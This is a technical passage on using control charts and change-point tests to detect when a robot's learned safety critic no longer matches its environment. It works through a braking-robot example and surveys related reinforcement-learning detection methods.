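Sensor noise changes the residual at every step, so a single high value is weak evidence of a shift. A control chart is a rule for deciding when a series of noisy values has left its normal level. Engineers have used these charts on production lines since the 1920s, and the same procedure works for a safety critic. The operator records residuals before any shift, estimates their mean and spread, expresses each new residual in units of that spread, and sets the monitor to raise an alarm when the series rises above a limit.

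Few people have done this with a safety critic. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares a learned safety value with its update after the next observation, much like the one-step residual. It uses the difference to move the filter's limit rather than to raise an alarm. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention that Rao and colleagues detect a robot policy's failures using a cumulative-sum chart with a limit calibrated on successful runs. Published figures on how fast the charts react come mostly from normally distributed data, so they apply to a critic only if its residuals are roughly normal and independent.

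### Standardising the residual

The robot's brake test, 0.1 s of full braking from 2 m/s at the start of each approach, gives a convenient series with one residual r per approach. Suppose that 200 approaches on the dry floor give residuals with mean m = 0.010 m and standard deviation s = 0.030 m. The mean is not zero because the critic has a small error of its own. Each later residual becomes

z = (r − m)/s

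A z of 2 means the step fell short of the prediction by two standard deviations more than usual. Taking one residual per approach also weakens the correlation between successive values, and that correlation can multiply false alarms.

The braking robot needs an alarm only for high values of z, since only a safety-reducing change endangers it. A one-sided chart can also detect such a change sooner. If the operator tolerates one false alarm in 370 samples, a chart that checks each value separately needs a limit of 3 to cover both directions, but only 2.78 to cover one. For a car in a bend, where too much caution is also dangerous, the monitor can run a second chart on −z, though this adds false alarms.

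### Three charts and their parameters

The Shewhart chart looks at one value at a time and raises an alarm when

z_t > c

The chart's only parameter is the limit c, usually set to 3. A standard normal value exceeds 3 about once in 740 samples. The chart tests each value separately, so ten values of 2.5 in a row have no more effect than one.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) smooths the series first:

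E_t = λ·z_t + (1−λ)·E_{t−1}, with E_0 = 0

The chart raises an alarm when E_t > L·√(λ/(2−λ)). The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older samples lose influence. With λ = 0.2, the last ten samples carry 89% of the weight, and with λ = 1 the chart is a Shewhart chart. The square root is the standard deviation that E_t settles to when nothing has shifted, so L, like c, is a number of standard deviations. For λ = 0.2 the square root is 1/3, so a limit of 0.9 corresponds to L = 2.7.

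The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the excess over an allowance k and never falls below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with S_0 = 0

The chart raises an alarm when the sum S_t > h. The allowance k determines which shifts make the sum grow. With k = 0.5, if the mean of z rises to 0.4, the sum still tends to fall back to zero and reaches h only by chance. If the mean rises to 1.5, the sum gains 1 per sample on average. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real shifts.

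### Where the CUSUM comes from

The allowance k follows from a comparison of two hypotheses. Before the shift, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After it, the mean is δ, a size that the designer fixes in advance, and the standard deviation is unchanged. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities at a value z is

ln f₁(z)/f₀(z) = −(z−δ)²/2 + z²/2 = δ·(z − δ/2)

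A value above δ/2 is therefore evidence for the shift, and a value below δ/2 is evidence against it. For independent samples, the logarithms add, so if the shift had begun at sample j, the evidence at time t would be the sum of δ·(z_i − δ/2) from i = j to t. Because j is unknown, the test uses the largest sum over all possible starting points, or zero if every sum is negative.

The best sum ending at t is the best sum ending at t−1 plus the new term, unless the result is negative, in which case the test restarts from zero. The test therefore doesn't need to retry every starting point at each step. Dividing by δ gives the CUSUM formula with k = δ/2. A chart with k = 0.5 is thus the likelihood-ratio test for a shift of one standard deviation, and its limit h corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of δ·h.

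The same derivation works for a critic that predicts a probability of failure, with a different pair of hypotheses. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, describe a CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes that medical statisticians use to follow the results of surgery. If p is the predicted probability, y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the designer wants to detect a multiplication of the odds of failure by R, each run adds

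y·ln R − ln(1 − p + R·p)

With R = 2 and p = 0.01, a failure adds 0.68 to the sum and a run without failure subtracts 0.01. At p = 0.5, a failure adds only 0.29 because the critic's predicted probability of failure was already high. The chart is slow to detect a shift when failures are rare. If every run has p = 0.01 and the odds of failure have doubled, the sum gains 0.0038 per run on average and takes about 800 runs to reach 3. The chart also needs true outcomes, which are missing for runs that the filter interrupted. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) extends the chart to other errors, such as forecasts too close to 0 and 1, and tests it on an image classifier.

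### The three charts worked by hand

Suppose the first five brake tests are run on the dry floor, and a film of dust then lowers the friction coefficient from 0.6 to about 0.47 before the sixth. This raises the mean residual by 0.038 m, or 1.27 standard deviations. The change looks small on the chart, but the stopping distance at 2 m/s grows from 0.34 m to 0.43 m. A filter that still starts braking 0.34 m from the wall would let the robot hit it at 0.93 m/s.

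The Shewhart chart uses c = 3, the EWMA chart uses λ = 0.2 with a limit of 0.9, and the CUSUM chart uses k = 0.5 with h = 4.

| Sample | z (Shewhart) | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.068 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0 |
| 6 (after the shift) | 1.4 | 0.322 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.418 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.714 | 2.6 |
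| 9 | 0.6 | 0.691 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.893 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.954 (alarm) | 4.6 (alarm) |

On sample 8, for example, the EWMA is 0.2 × 1.9 + 0.8 × 0.418 = 0.714, and the CUSUM is 1.2 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.6. Both charts raise the alarm on sample 11, the sixth after the shift.

The Shewhart chart never fires, since the largest value is 1.9 and the limit is 3. That limit does allow fewer false alarms than this CUSUM, which would produce one in roughly 340 samples. A limit of 2.75 would make the false alarm rates about equal, but the largest value would still be well below it.

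The CUSUM was last at zero on sample 5, so the shift probably began with sample 6. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the new mean as k plus the final sum divided by the number of samples since the last zero. Here that is 0.5 + 4.6/6 = 1.27 standard deviations, or 0.038 m. The estimate tends to be somewhat high, because noise that pushes the sum up also helps trigger the alarm.

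A long run of better-than-predicted steps can push an EWMA below zero, which delays the next alarm. One-sided versions prevent this by resetting negative values to zero, as the CUSUM does. With this change, the EWMA in the example reaches 0.904 on the tenth value and raises the alarm one approach earlier, but it also gives more false alarms at the same limit.

### Large sudden shifts and small lasting ones

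Water on the floor (μ = 0.2) adds 0.127 m to the brake test's residual, or 4.2 standard deviations. Leaving noise aside, the Shewhart chart fires on the first wet approach. Starting from zero, the CUSUM reaches only 3.7 and the EWMA 0.85 on that approach, so both fire on the second. That delay can matter a great deal, because any approach may end in a collision with the wall.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of samples before an alarm for shifts of different sizes. These charts are two-sided and assume independent normal values with a known mean and spread.

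| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, c = 3 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The Shewhart chart takes four times as long as EWMA or CUSUM to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, and it gives more false alarms. It is the fastest of the three for shifts of three standard deviations or more. EWMA and CUSUM perform nearly equally at every shift size, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of taste, though the CUSUM's sum also shows when the shift began.

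A safety monitor has to detect both sudden changes, such as a wet floor, and gradual ones, such as tyre wear, so it makes sense to run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together. The pair produces more false alarms than either chart alone, so one or both limits have to go up slightly.

After a repair, the operator may want a more sensitive chart for a while in case the repair did not work. A head start provides this by setting S_0 to h/2 instead of zero. In the two-sided CUSUM of the table, it cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 samples, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. If nothing is wrong, the extra sensitivity soon disappears as the sum falls to zero. In the hand-worked sequence, a sum that starts at 2 reaches zero by the fifth value.

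All of these charts look for a change in the mean, but some shifts mainly change the spread, as the socks on Domberg and Schildbach's model car did. A floor with scattered slippery spots could do the same to a critic's residuals. The remedy in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* is a second CUSUM on

v = (√|z| − 0.822)/0.349

which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the shift and rises when z becomes more variable. With k = 0.25 and h = 6, it detects a 50% increase in the standard deviation after 19 samples on average, compared with 103 for a Shewhart chart of v with the same false-alarm rate. A change in the mean of z also raises v, so an alarm on the second chart alone is the one that points to the spread.

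### Faults in the reference data

Every z is computed from the estimated m and s, so an error in either affects every z for as long as the chart runs. With 25 reference values, the standard error of the mean is 0.2 standard deviations. If the estimated mean is too low by that amount, every z is 0.2 too high, and the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 gives a false alarm about every 100 samples instead of every 340. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, false alarms come about every 1,400 samples, but real shifts take longer to detect.

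Gandy and Kvaløy simulated this problem for a CUSUM designed to run for 100 samples on average before a false alarm. With 50 reference values, the actual average was below 50 in more than a fifth of cases. The error was still substantial with 1,000 values. Correcting the limit so that the average over all possible reference samples is 100 hardly helps, because a few very long runs dominate that average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes the same distinction between the average over reference samples and the chart that one particular sample produces, which is the only chart a robot's operator has.

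The correction that Gandy and Kvaløy propose uses the bootstrap, which means drawing artificial samples from the recorded one:

1. Draw as many values as the reference data contain, with replacement, and compute a new mean and spread from them.
2. Find the limit that this artificial sample would suggest, and the limit that a chart with its mean and spread would really need on the original reference data.
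3. Repeat about 1,000 times and raise the chart's limit by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the repetitions.

In about nine cases out of ten, the chart then runs at least as long between false alarms as intended, and real alarms come only slightly later. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 100 reference values in which the correction raises the limit of an EWMA from 0.98 to 1.13. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of measurements, after simulations with 25, 50 and 100. Its chart monitors the ratio of two quantities in short production runs, so this minimum is at best a rough guide for a critic.

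The shape of the distribution also matters, especially for the Shewhart chart, which depends entirely on the upper tail. If the residuals were exponentially distributed, they would exceed the mean by three standard deviations once in 55 samples, compared with once in 740 for a normal distribution. In simulations by Gandy and Kvaløy, a bootstrap that assumed normal data did not achieve its guaranteed performance on exponential data. A bootstrap that resampled the recorded values did well, particularly with 500 of them.

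If the reference data already contain a shift, the chart has the opposite problem and responds too slowly. Suppose the dust had been on the floor for 30% of the reference approaches. The estimated mean then rises by 0.38 of the true standard deviation, and the estimated spread grows by 16%. On the hand-worked sequence, the CUSUM now ends at 1.6 instead of 4.6. Its average gain per sample after the shift falls from 0.77 to 0.27, so it needs about 15 samples to reach the limit instead of 5. Plotting the reference residuals in time order, alongside a record of floor cleaning and tyre changes, will often reveal the problem. Deleting individual high values without a physical reason does not fix it, because that makes the estimated spread too small.

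Some software has this fault built in. Franck and colleagues note that the Page–Hinkley test, a popular drift detector in machine learning, is mathematically the same as the CUSUM, but that its users mostly replace the fixed reference mean with the average of all observations so far. The shift then changes the average it is measured against. On the hand-worked sequence, with k unchanged, this version's statistic never exceeds 1.42. The short history exaggerates the effect, but a running average can mask a gradual shift for a long time. Franck and colleagues also find little or no discussion of the spread in that literature, so a software package's default threshold is meaningless until the residuals are in standard units.

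The critic's training data are unsuitable as a reference because a network usually fits the transitions it has trained on better than new ones, which makes the residuals look too small. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) avoids this by fitting a model of a 3D-printing process on one batch and setting the alarm limit on an independent second batch. Reference data also go out of date. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that updating the policy or the network that encodes the sensor data can change both the states a robot visits and the features its detectors use. After such an update, the old m and s may no longer describe normal behaviour, even though the floor is the same.

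Cao and colleagues monitor a barrier certificate, a learned function B whose expected value must not rise from one step to the next while the system is in the safe region. This condition sets the normal level, so they need no reference data. The monitor starts with M = 1 and at each step multiplies M by 1 + b·(B(x′) − B(x)), where it sets the weight b using only earlier steps. If B meets the condition, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α in a run is at most α.

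In tests with a robot arm, Cao and colleagues rotated the commands or pushed the hand, and 83 of 180 runs left the permitted workspace. With an alarm that stopped the arm, 19 did. They had lowered the alarm limit early in each run to get faster alarms, which loosened the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, although no fault-free run raised an alarm. Some of the remaining exits came within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence built up to raise an alarm. The method does not transfer directly to the residual of an approximate critic. The robot's residual averages 0.010 m on the dry floor, so a test of whether its mean exceeds zero would eventually raise an alarm without any shift.

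### Charting by region

A single m and s are adequate only if the normal residual behaves the same way everywhere, which is not true for the braking robot. A speed error of 0.05 m/s changes the critic's value by 0.017 m at 2 m/s but by 0.004 m at 0.5 m/s. If the robot performs half of its brake tests at each speed, and the normal spread is 0.030 m at the higher speed and 0.010 m at the lower, the pooled spread is 0.022 m.

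| Speed | Extra residual on the wet floor | Divided by the spread at that speed | Divided by the pooled spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.127 m | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.027 m | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Pooling residuals across speeds hides most of the signal at low speed. At high speed it causes more false alarms, because an ordinary residual exceeds the Shewhart limit about once in 80 tests instead of once in 740. A robot would therefore set off the alarm more often just by driving faster.

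The remedy is to divide the state space into bands of speed and distance to the nearest hazard, estimate m and s in each band, and use them to standardise that band's residuals. The chart must exclude regions where the critic's output is saturated. Residuals there are almost always zero, so s is tiny and a trivial disturbance would produce an enormous z. A designer can instead use regression to predict the normal residual from speed and distance, then chart the difference between the actual and predicted residuals, as Gandy and Kvaløy do for patients with different risks. Their method adjusts only the mean, so a critic whose residuals also vary in spread needs a second regression for s.

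A single CUSUM that combines the standardised values from all bands is the quickest to detect a shift across the whole building, but it can miss a local one. If the dust lies in a single aisle that accounts for a fifth of the approaches, the overall mean of z rises by only 0.25, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 tends to fall back to zero. On a separate chart for that aisle, the mean rises by the full 1.27. Separate charts do not add to the false alarms as long as each residual updates only one of them, but each chart collects samples more slowly. Charting several signals on every sample can cause more false alarms, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns of this multiple-testing problem when many features are monitored at once.

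*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) finds local shifts in a prediction model without fixed regions, which helps when nobody knows in advance which regions matter. It runs one-sided EWMA charts on the largest residuals in each batch and on the logarithm of their variance, which grows when affected and unaffected regions mix. In the dusty aisle, however, the standard deviation of the mixture rises by only 12%, so the variance chart would need many approaches to detect the shift. Fixed bands, on the other hand, each need their own reference data. Three bands of speed and four of distance, with 100 brake tests in each combination, require 1,200 tests before monitoring can begin.

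## Detecting a change of unknown kind or size

The allowance k in a plain CUSUM is set before monitoring begins and determines the size of shift that the chart detects best. An operator can record how residuals behave on a dry floor, but rarely has data from the floor conditions that will later cause problems. Cooper and Meyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, point out that the proofs of the CUSUM's near-optimality require each step to add the log-likelihood ratio between the true distributions before and after the change. One workaround is to run several CUSUMs with different allowances. In some of Cooper and Meyn's simulations, a rule learned from several CUSUM sums did better than a fixed limit on any one of them.

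Other tests don't require the distribution after the change, and some don't require a model of the distribution before it either. As a result, they raise alarms more slowly, which matters for a robot that may hit the wall on its next approach.

### Estimating the size of the shift

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the size of the shift from the data. In the derivation of the CUSUM, the evidence for a rise of δ at sample j was the sum of δ·(z_i − δ/2) over the n samples since then. That sum equals n·(δ·z̄ − δ²/2), where z̄ is the average of those samples, and it is largest at δ = z̄. Substituting this value and trying every starting point gives

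G_t = max over j of n·z̄²/2, where n = t − j + 1

A monitor that looks only for safety-reducing changes ignores starting points with a negative z̄. In the hand-worked series of brake tests, where dust settled before sample 6, the calculation on sample 11 looks like this:

| Assumed start | Samples since then | Estimated shift z̄ | Evidence n·z̄²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.92 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.10 | 4.24 |
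| 6 | 6 | 1.27 | 4.81 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.24 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.35 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.45 | 2.10 |

The largest value occurs at the correct starting point. Because the test searches over sizes as well as starting points, noise alone produces higher values than in a CUSUM, so the limit has to be higher. A limit of 5 gives about the same false alarm rate as the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4. With that limit, the GLR test falls just short of an alarm on sample 11, where the CUSUM raises one, because the dust's effect is close to one standard deviation, the size for which k = 0.5 is ideal. The GLR test detects water on the floor sooner than the CUSUM. A single residual of 4.2 standard deviations gives 4.2²/2 = 8.8, so the GLR test raises an alarm on the first wet approach and the CUSUM on the second.

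For small shifts, the GLR test is faster than the CUSUM only when false alarms must be very rare. By standard approximations, a CUSUM that averages one false alarm per 100,000 samples has a limit of about 9.7 and takes about 280 samples on average to detect a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. At the same false-alarm rate, the GLR test has a limit of about 11 and takes roughly half as many samples.

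The same method works for other kinds of change. If the mean stays at zero but the spread changes, the evidence is n·(v − 1 − ln v)/2, where v is the average of z² since the assumed start of the change. A 50% rise in the standard deviation adds about 0.22 per sample. Searching over starting points takes more computation, because the estimate differs for each one and no simple recursion covers them all. The monitor can limit the search to a recent window, such as the last 200 samples. The false-alarm rate still depends on the residuals being independent and normally distributed, and on the reference data giving an accurate mean and spread.

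### Comparing two windows

A two-sample test compares a window of recent values with a reference sample, without assuming that the values are normally distributed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is the largest difference, over all values x, between the shares of the two samples that lie at or below x. Four of the five brake tests before the dust gave values at or below 0.2, but none of the last five did, so D = 0.8.

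*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, September 2026) applies this test to two simulated agents that learn to cooperate. One agent, the speaker, sees a goal colour and sends a message to the other, the listener, which must move to the landmark of that colour. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the experimenters changed either the landmark colours or the rule for which landmark earned the reward. The detector monitored the return, which is the total reward of an episode. It kept 25 values, compared the latest 10 with a sample of the earlier ones, and raised an alarm when D exceeded √(−ln α/m). With α = 0.0002 and m = 10, that limit is 0.92.

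They tried the raw return, a moving average over 8 episodes, and a measure of how strongly that average fluctuated. Each scenario had three runs. Each cell gives the reward change first, then the colour change.

| Signal | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 18,424 / 4,178, each in one run of three | 0 / 0.3 |
| Moving average | 104 / 52 | 298 / 300 |
| Fluctuation of the average | 251 / 262 | 10.7 / 8.3 |

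The moving average has the shortest delays, 52 and 104 episodes, but they are no evidence of detection. It raises about 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, so chance alone would produce an alarm about 67 episodes after any date. The false alarms probably occur because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns, while the limit on D assumes independent values. With the raw return, an alarm is too hard to trigger. If both samples hold 10 values, D changes in steps of 0.1 and only D = 1 exceeds the limit, so every recent value must be above every earlier one, or all must be below.

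The third signal detects the changes, since its false alarms are about 2,000 episodes apart and its delays are much shorter. But it is sensitive to its settings. In the colour-change scenario, averaging over 10 episodes instead of 8 lengthened the delay from 262 to 1,100 episodes. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also compared settings on the same three runs they report for this scenario, so new runs might give worse results.

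A window test is slow for the braking robot. The dust shifts the residuals by 1.27 standard deviations, giving a D of about 0.47 between the underlying distributions. With α = 0.0002, two equal windows need about 40 approaches each before a difference of that size exceeds the limit. Using all 200 reference approaches reduces the recent window to about 23. A fixed reference is also safer than a sliding one, which adapts to a gradual change as a running average does and no longer reveals a sudden change once both windows contain only data from after it. The test is most useful as a second monitor for changes in the shape of the distribution, such as those caused by a few slippery patches that leave most residuals unaffected.

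### Betting against an unchanged environment

Conformal test martingales offer a guarantee without a known distribution or a fixed window length. The idea is that a gambler with a capital of 1 bets that recent residuals are unusual. If nothing has changed, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so a large capital is evidence of a shift. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applied the idea to change points. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, turned it into a procedure for deciding when to retrain a predictor:

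1. Compute a score for each new sample, such as the residual r.
2. Rank it. The number p is the share of all scores so far that are lower, with random tie-breaking, so a very high residual has p close to 1.
3. Multiply the capital by 1 + ε·(p − 0.5). Setting ε to 1 bets on high residuals, −1 on low ones, and 0 places no bet.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a limit c.

The method assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution satisfy this, whatever the distribution's shape. Under exchangeability, the ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so each bet multiplies the capital by 1 on average. The limit c then bounds the risk of a false alarm through Ville's inequality (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), as it does in Cao and colleagues' monitor. With c =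 100, that risk is at most 1% over the monitor's whole life. A CUSUM, by contrast, will give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

This guarantee delays detection. Vovk and colleagues divide the initial capital equally among the three bets and move a small share between them at each step. No bet can multiply its capital by more than 1.5 per sample, so an alarm at 100 takes at least 15 samples, however slippery the floor is. Over the six dusty brake tests, with ranks taken against a large reference sample, the bet on high residuals multiplies its capital by only 6.6. Ranks don't record the size of a residual, so one of 4 standard deviations counts no more than one just above the previous maximum. *Betting on Moments* (2026) is about designing better betting functions, which can shorten the delay as long as their average over uniform ranks remains 1.

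A long quiet period causes a second delay. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million unchanged samples was 10^−1720, and a gambler would have to win all of that back. Their remedy is to restart the betting, in the same way that a CUSUM restarts from zero. If g is the factor by which the latest bet changes the capital, the CUSUM version updates its statistic by

C_n = g·max(C_{n−1}, 1)

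and the Shiryaev–Roberts version, which adds the evidence over all starting points instead of taking the largest, uses

R_n = g·(R_{n−1} + 1)

With a limit of c, either version guarantees an average of at least c samples before a false alarm, but it no longer keeps the lifetime risk of a false alarm to 1%. The time to a false alarm varies widely between runs. In simulations of the Shiryaev–Roberts version with c set to one million, the middle half of false alarms came after 320,000 to 1,561,000 samples.

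Their main test, now five years old, used a wine-quality predictor trained on white wines and then given red ones. The median detection delay was 64 to 70 wines, depending on the version, when the score was a random forest's signed prediction error, and 203 to 222 when it was the absolute error. This supports keeping the sign of a critic's residual, although other shifts may not push errors as consistently in one direction. Distance to the nearest training example detected the change fastest, with a median delay of 27 to 29 wines, but this score also reacts to unfamiliar inputs for which the predictions remain good.

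Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a working robot. If the new schedule puts all the fast approaches in the afternoon, the residuals change with the time of day and their order matters. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding samples in shuffled batches, which removes harmless patterns within a batch but means waiting for each batch to fill. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the assumption when the scores come from a learner that is still adapting. The same doubt applies to a safety critic that trains during operation.

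E-detectors let the designer choose a different assumption. *The Premise Is the Problem* cites Shin and colleagues (2024) for these detectors, which are built from e-processes, a broader class of betting capital. The detector again uses R_n = g·(R_{n−1} + 1), but g can be any non-negative factor whose average, given the past, is at most 1 while the environment is acceptable. R then rises by at most 1 per sample on average, so it needs at least c samples on average to reach c.

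For the robot, the designer could define acceptable as a mean residual of at most 0.02 m at every step, given the past. If no residual is below −0.10 m, the factor

g = 1 + 8·(r − 0.02)

never becomes negative and has an average of at most 1. The critic's normal error of 0.010 m then causes no trouble, and the residuals need not be normal or exchangeable. With a limit of 340, to match the CUSUM's average time to a false alarm, and leaving noise aside, this detector takes 8 approaches to detect water and 21 to detect dust. The CUSUM takes 2 and 6. An operator who trusts the reference data will prefer the CUSUM, at least for sudden shifts. The e-detector suits slower wear, or a robot whose residuals have a different spread every week.

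### Change-point methods for reinforcement learning

Methods built for learning agents mostly monitor rewards or dynamics to signal when the agent should learn a new policy. The main online designs date from 2020 and 2021, so their performance figures are out of date, but the designs show how to handle two practical problems.

One is that an environment may switch between a few recurring conditions. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, train a separate dynamics model for each condition the agent has met, which they call a context. Each model is an ensemble of networks that predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward. At every step, each known context k updates its own CUSUM:

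W_k = max(0, W_k + ln(p_k/p_current))

Here p_k is the probability density that model k gives to the observed outcome, and p_current is the density under the model in use. If the robot has a model of the wet floor from last winter, this is a plain CUSUM with the correct distribution after the change, and the model that triggers the alarm also shows which condition has occurred.

An additional statistic covers contexts that the agent has never met. It compares the model's probability density at the observed outcome with its density at an outcome δ standard deviations from the prediction, where δ is the smallest change of interest. For one variable whose prediction error is e standard deviations, each step adds (e² − δ²)/2 to the statistic. In the wet braking step, the dry-floor model gets the speed wrong by 0.39 m/s, which is 7.8 standard deviations if the sensor noise is 0.05 m/s. With δ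 = 2, this error adds 28 to the statistic, so four such steps exceed the limit of 100 that Alegre and colleagues used. However, like an average of absolute errors, the statistic does not show the direction of the change.

Alegre and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, and on a maze with moving walls. It detected joint faults and new target speeds within a few steps and recognised earlier contexts when they returned. But it assigned a headwind to the default context, because the wind barely changed the transitions and the existing policy still earned a good reward. That is acceptable when the goal is reward, but the same small change in the dynamics could matter for a safety filter with a narrow margin. In theory, the false-alarm rate at this limit is about 10^−43, but only if the probability models are exact. Learned models are not exact, so the method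 starts testing for changes only after a warm-up period in each new context.

The other problem is that the main controller may itself be changing. *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) compares the returns of a learning agent at two stages of training, 10 iterations apart. A difference could come from the environment or from the new policy, so the method reweights both sets of runs to estimate the average return that one common policy would have had at each stage. For example, an action counts double if this policy would choose it twice as often as the policy that took it. A bootstrap test then decides whether the two averages differ. If they do, a counter rises by 1; otherwise it falls by 1, but never below zero. The method raises an alarm when the counter reaches 3.

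If each test gives a false positive 5% of the time, the counter takes about 8,000 tests on average to reach 3 by chance. This average depends heavily on the reweighting. In a toy problem, a poorly chosen common policy raised the false-positive rate to 17%, which would reduce the average to about 220 tests. Canonaco and colleagues choose the common policy that keeps the weights as even as possible, which brought the rate back to 5%.

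On two standard control tasks, with 50 runs per setting, the method had no false or missed alarms. The average delay was 3.7 to 4.8 iterations of 100 episodes each, so several hundred episodes passed before the alarm. The method detects only changes that affect the average return, so a robot rewarded for fast deliveries could lose most of its braking margin without triggering an alarm.

### Testing a value function in recorded data

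To test whether the optimal Q-function has changed, Li and colleagues consider each possible change time u in the data and estimate one Q-function from the data before u and another from the data after it. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two estimates over all u, with less weight on times near the ends of the record, where one estimate uses little data. One version averages the difference over the states and actions in the data. Another takes the maximum over all states and actions. A third divides each difference by its standard error before taking the maximum, so that poorly estimated parts of the state space do not dominate the result.

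To test whether a difference is too large to be chance, the procedure multiplies the recorded one-step errors by random normal numbers and recalculates the statistic many times. The p-value is the share of recalculated values that exceed the original. Li and colleagues find the most recent change by applying the test to increasingly long stretches of data, all ending at the present, until it rejects stationarity. The agent then learns only from the data after that point. The test responds to both gradual and sudden changes. A change in the recording policy or in how often states occur does not violate its null hypothesis, so a new delivery schedule would not count as a shift.

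Their real-data example is the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent activity tips to doctors in their first year of training. The state included mood, sleep and step counts, the action was whether to send a tip, and the reward was the number of steps. People get used to such messages, so a policy that works in July may annoy them by November. Policies learned by allowing for changes over time added an average of about 100 steps a day per person in some medical specialties.

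Run on a robot's logs, this test could detect slow wear that the online chart missed. It would need to be adapted for safety values, because its proofs concern sums of rewards and a safety value is a minimum over margins. The proofs also assume that the effect of the starting state fades exponentially and that the basis functions can represent Q increasingly well. If the representation is poor, the test still controls false positives under the proofs' conditions but detects fewer real changes.

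In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) treat each run as a string of states and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn a recent run into an earlier one. The method uses no value function, rewards or dynamics model. However, a new main controller or a new route also changes the strings, so the method is suitable only if the controller and the tasks stay the same.

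### Choosing actions that reveal a shift

The policy that earns the most reward may hide the change that the operator wants to detect. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a simulated warehouse that has room for five items. When demand is low, keeping little stock is cheapest. If demand then rises, the warehouse sells out, and the operator cannot tell from the sales figures how many more customers would have bought something. Keeping the warehouse full costs more but lets the operator see the demand.

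The detector was a CUSUM on daily profit. Chen and colleagues compared the most profitable policy with one that always kept the warehouse full, at false-alarm rates of about 1% or less.

| Change in average daily demand | Delay with a full warehouse | Delay with the most profitable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 19 days | 175 days |
| 2 to 3 | 63 days | 344 days |
| 4 to 1.8 | 96 days | 228 days |

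The size of the gap depends on the CUSUM's allowance. With one setting, a fall in demand from 3 to 1 took 49 days to detect with a full warehouse and 165 days without one. With another setting, it took 17.5 and 22 days. Detection was faster with a full warehouse in every reported case.

Always keeping the warehouse full would waste money, so the method sets two limits on the detection statistic. Below the lower limit, the agent follows the profitable policy. Above it, the agent switches to the policy that is best for detection, and switches back if the statistic falls below that limit again. The method raises an alarm only when the statistic reaches the upper limit. Over 10,000 simulations, this earned more reward on average than using a single limit.

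The braking robot has the same problem, since cruising and gentle braking don't reveal a wet floor. Suppose it does a brake test only on every tenth approach, to save time. In the hand-worked series, the CUSUM reaches its limit on the sixth dusty test, about 60 approaches after the dust settles. Now add a lower limit of 2, above which the robot tests on every approach. The sum crosses this limit on the third test, so the alarm comes after about 33 approaches instead of 60. A false suspicion adds only a few brake tests.

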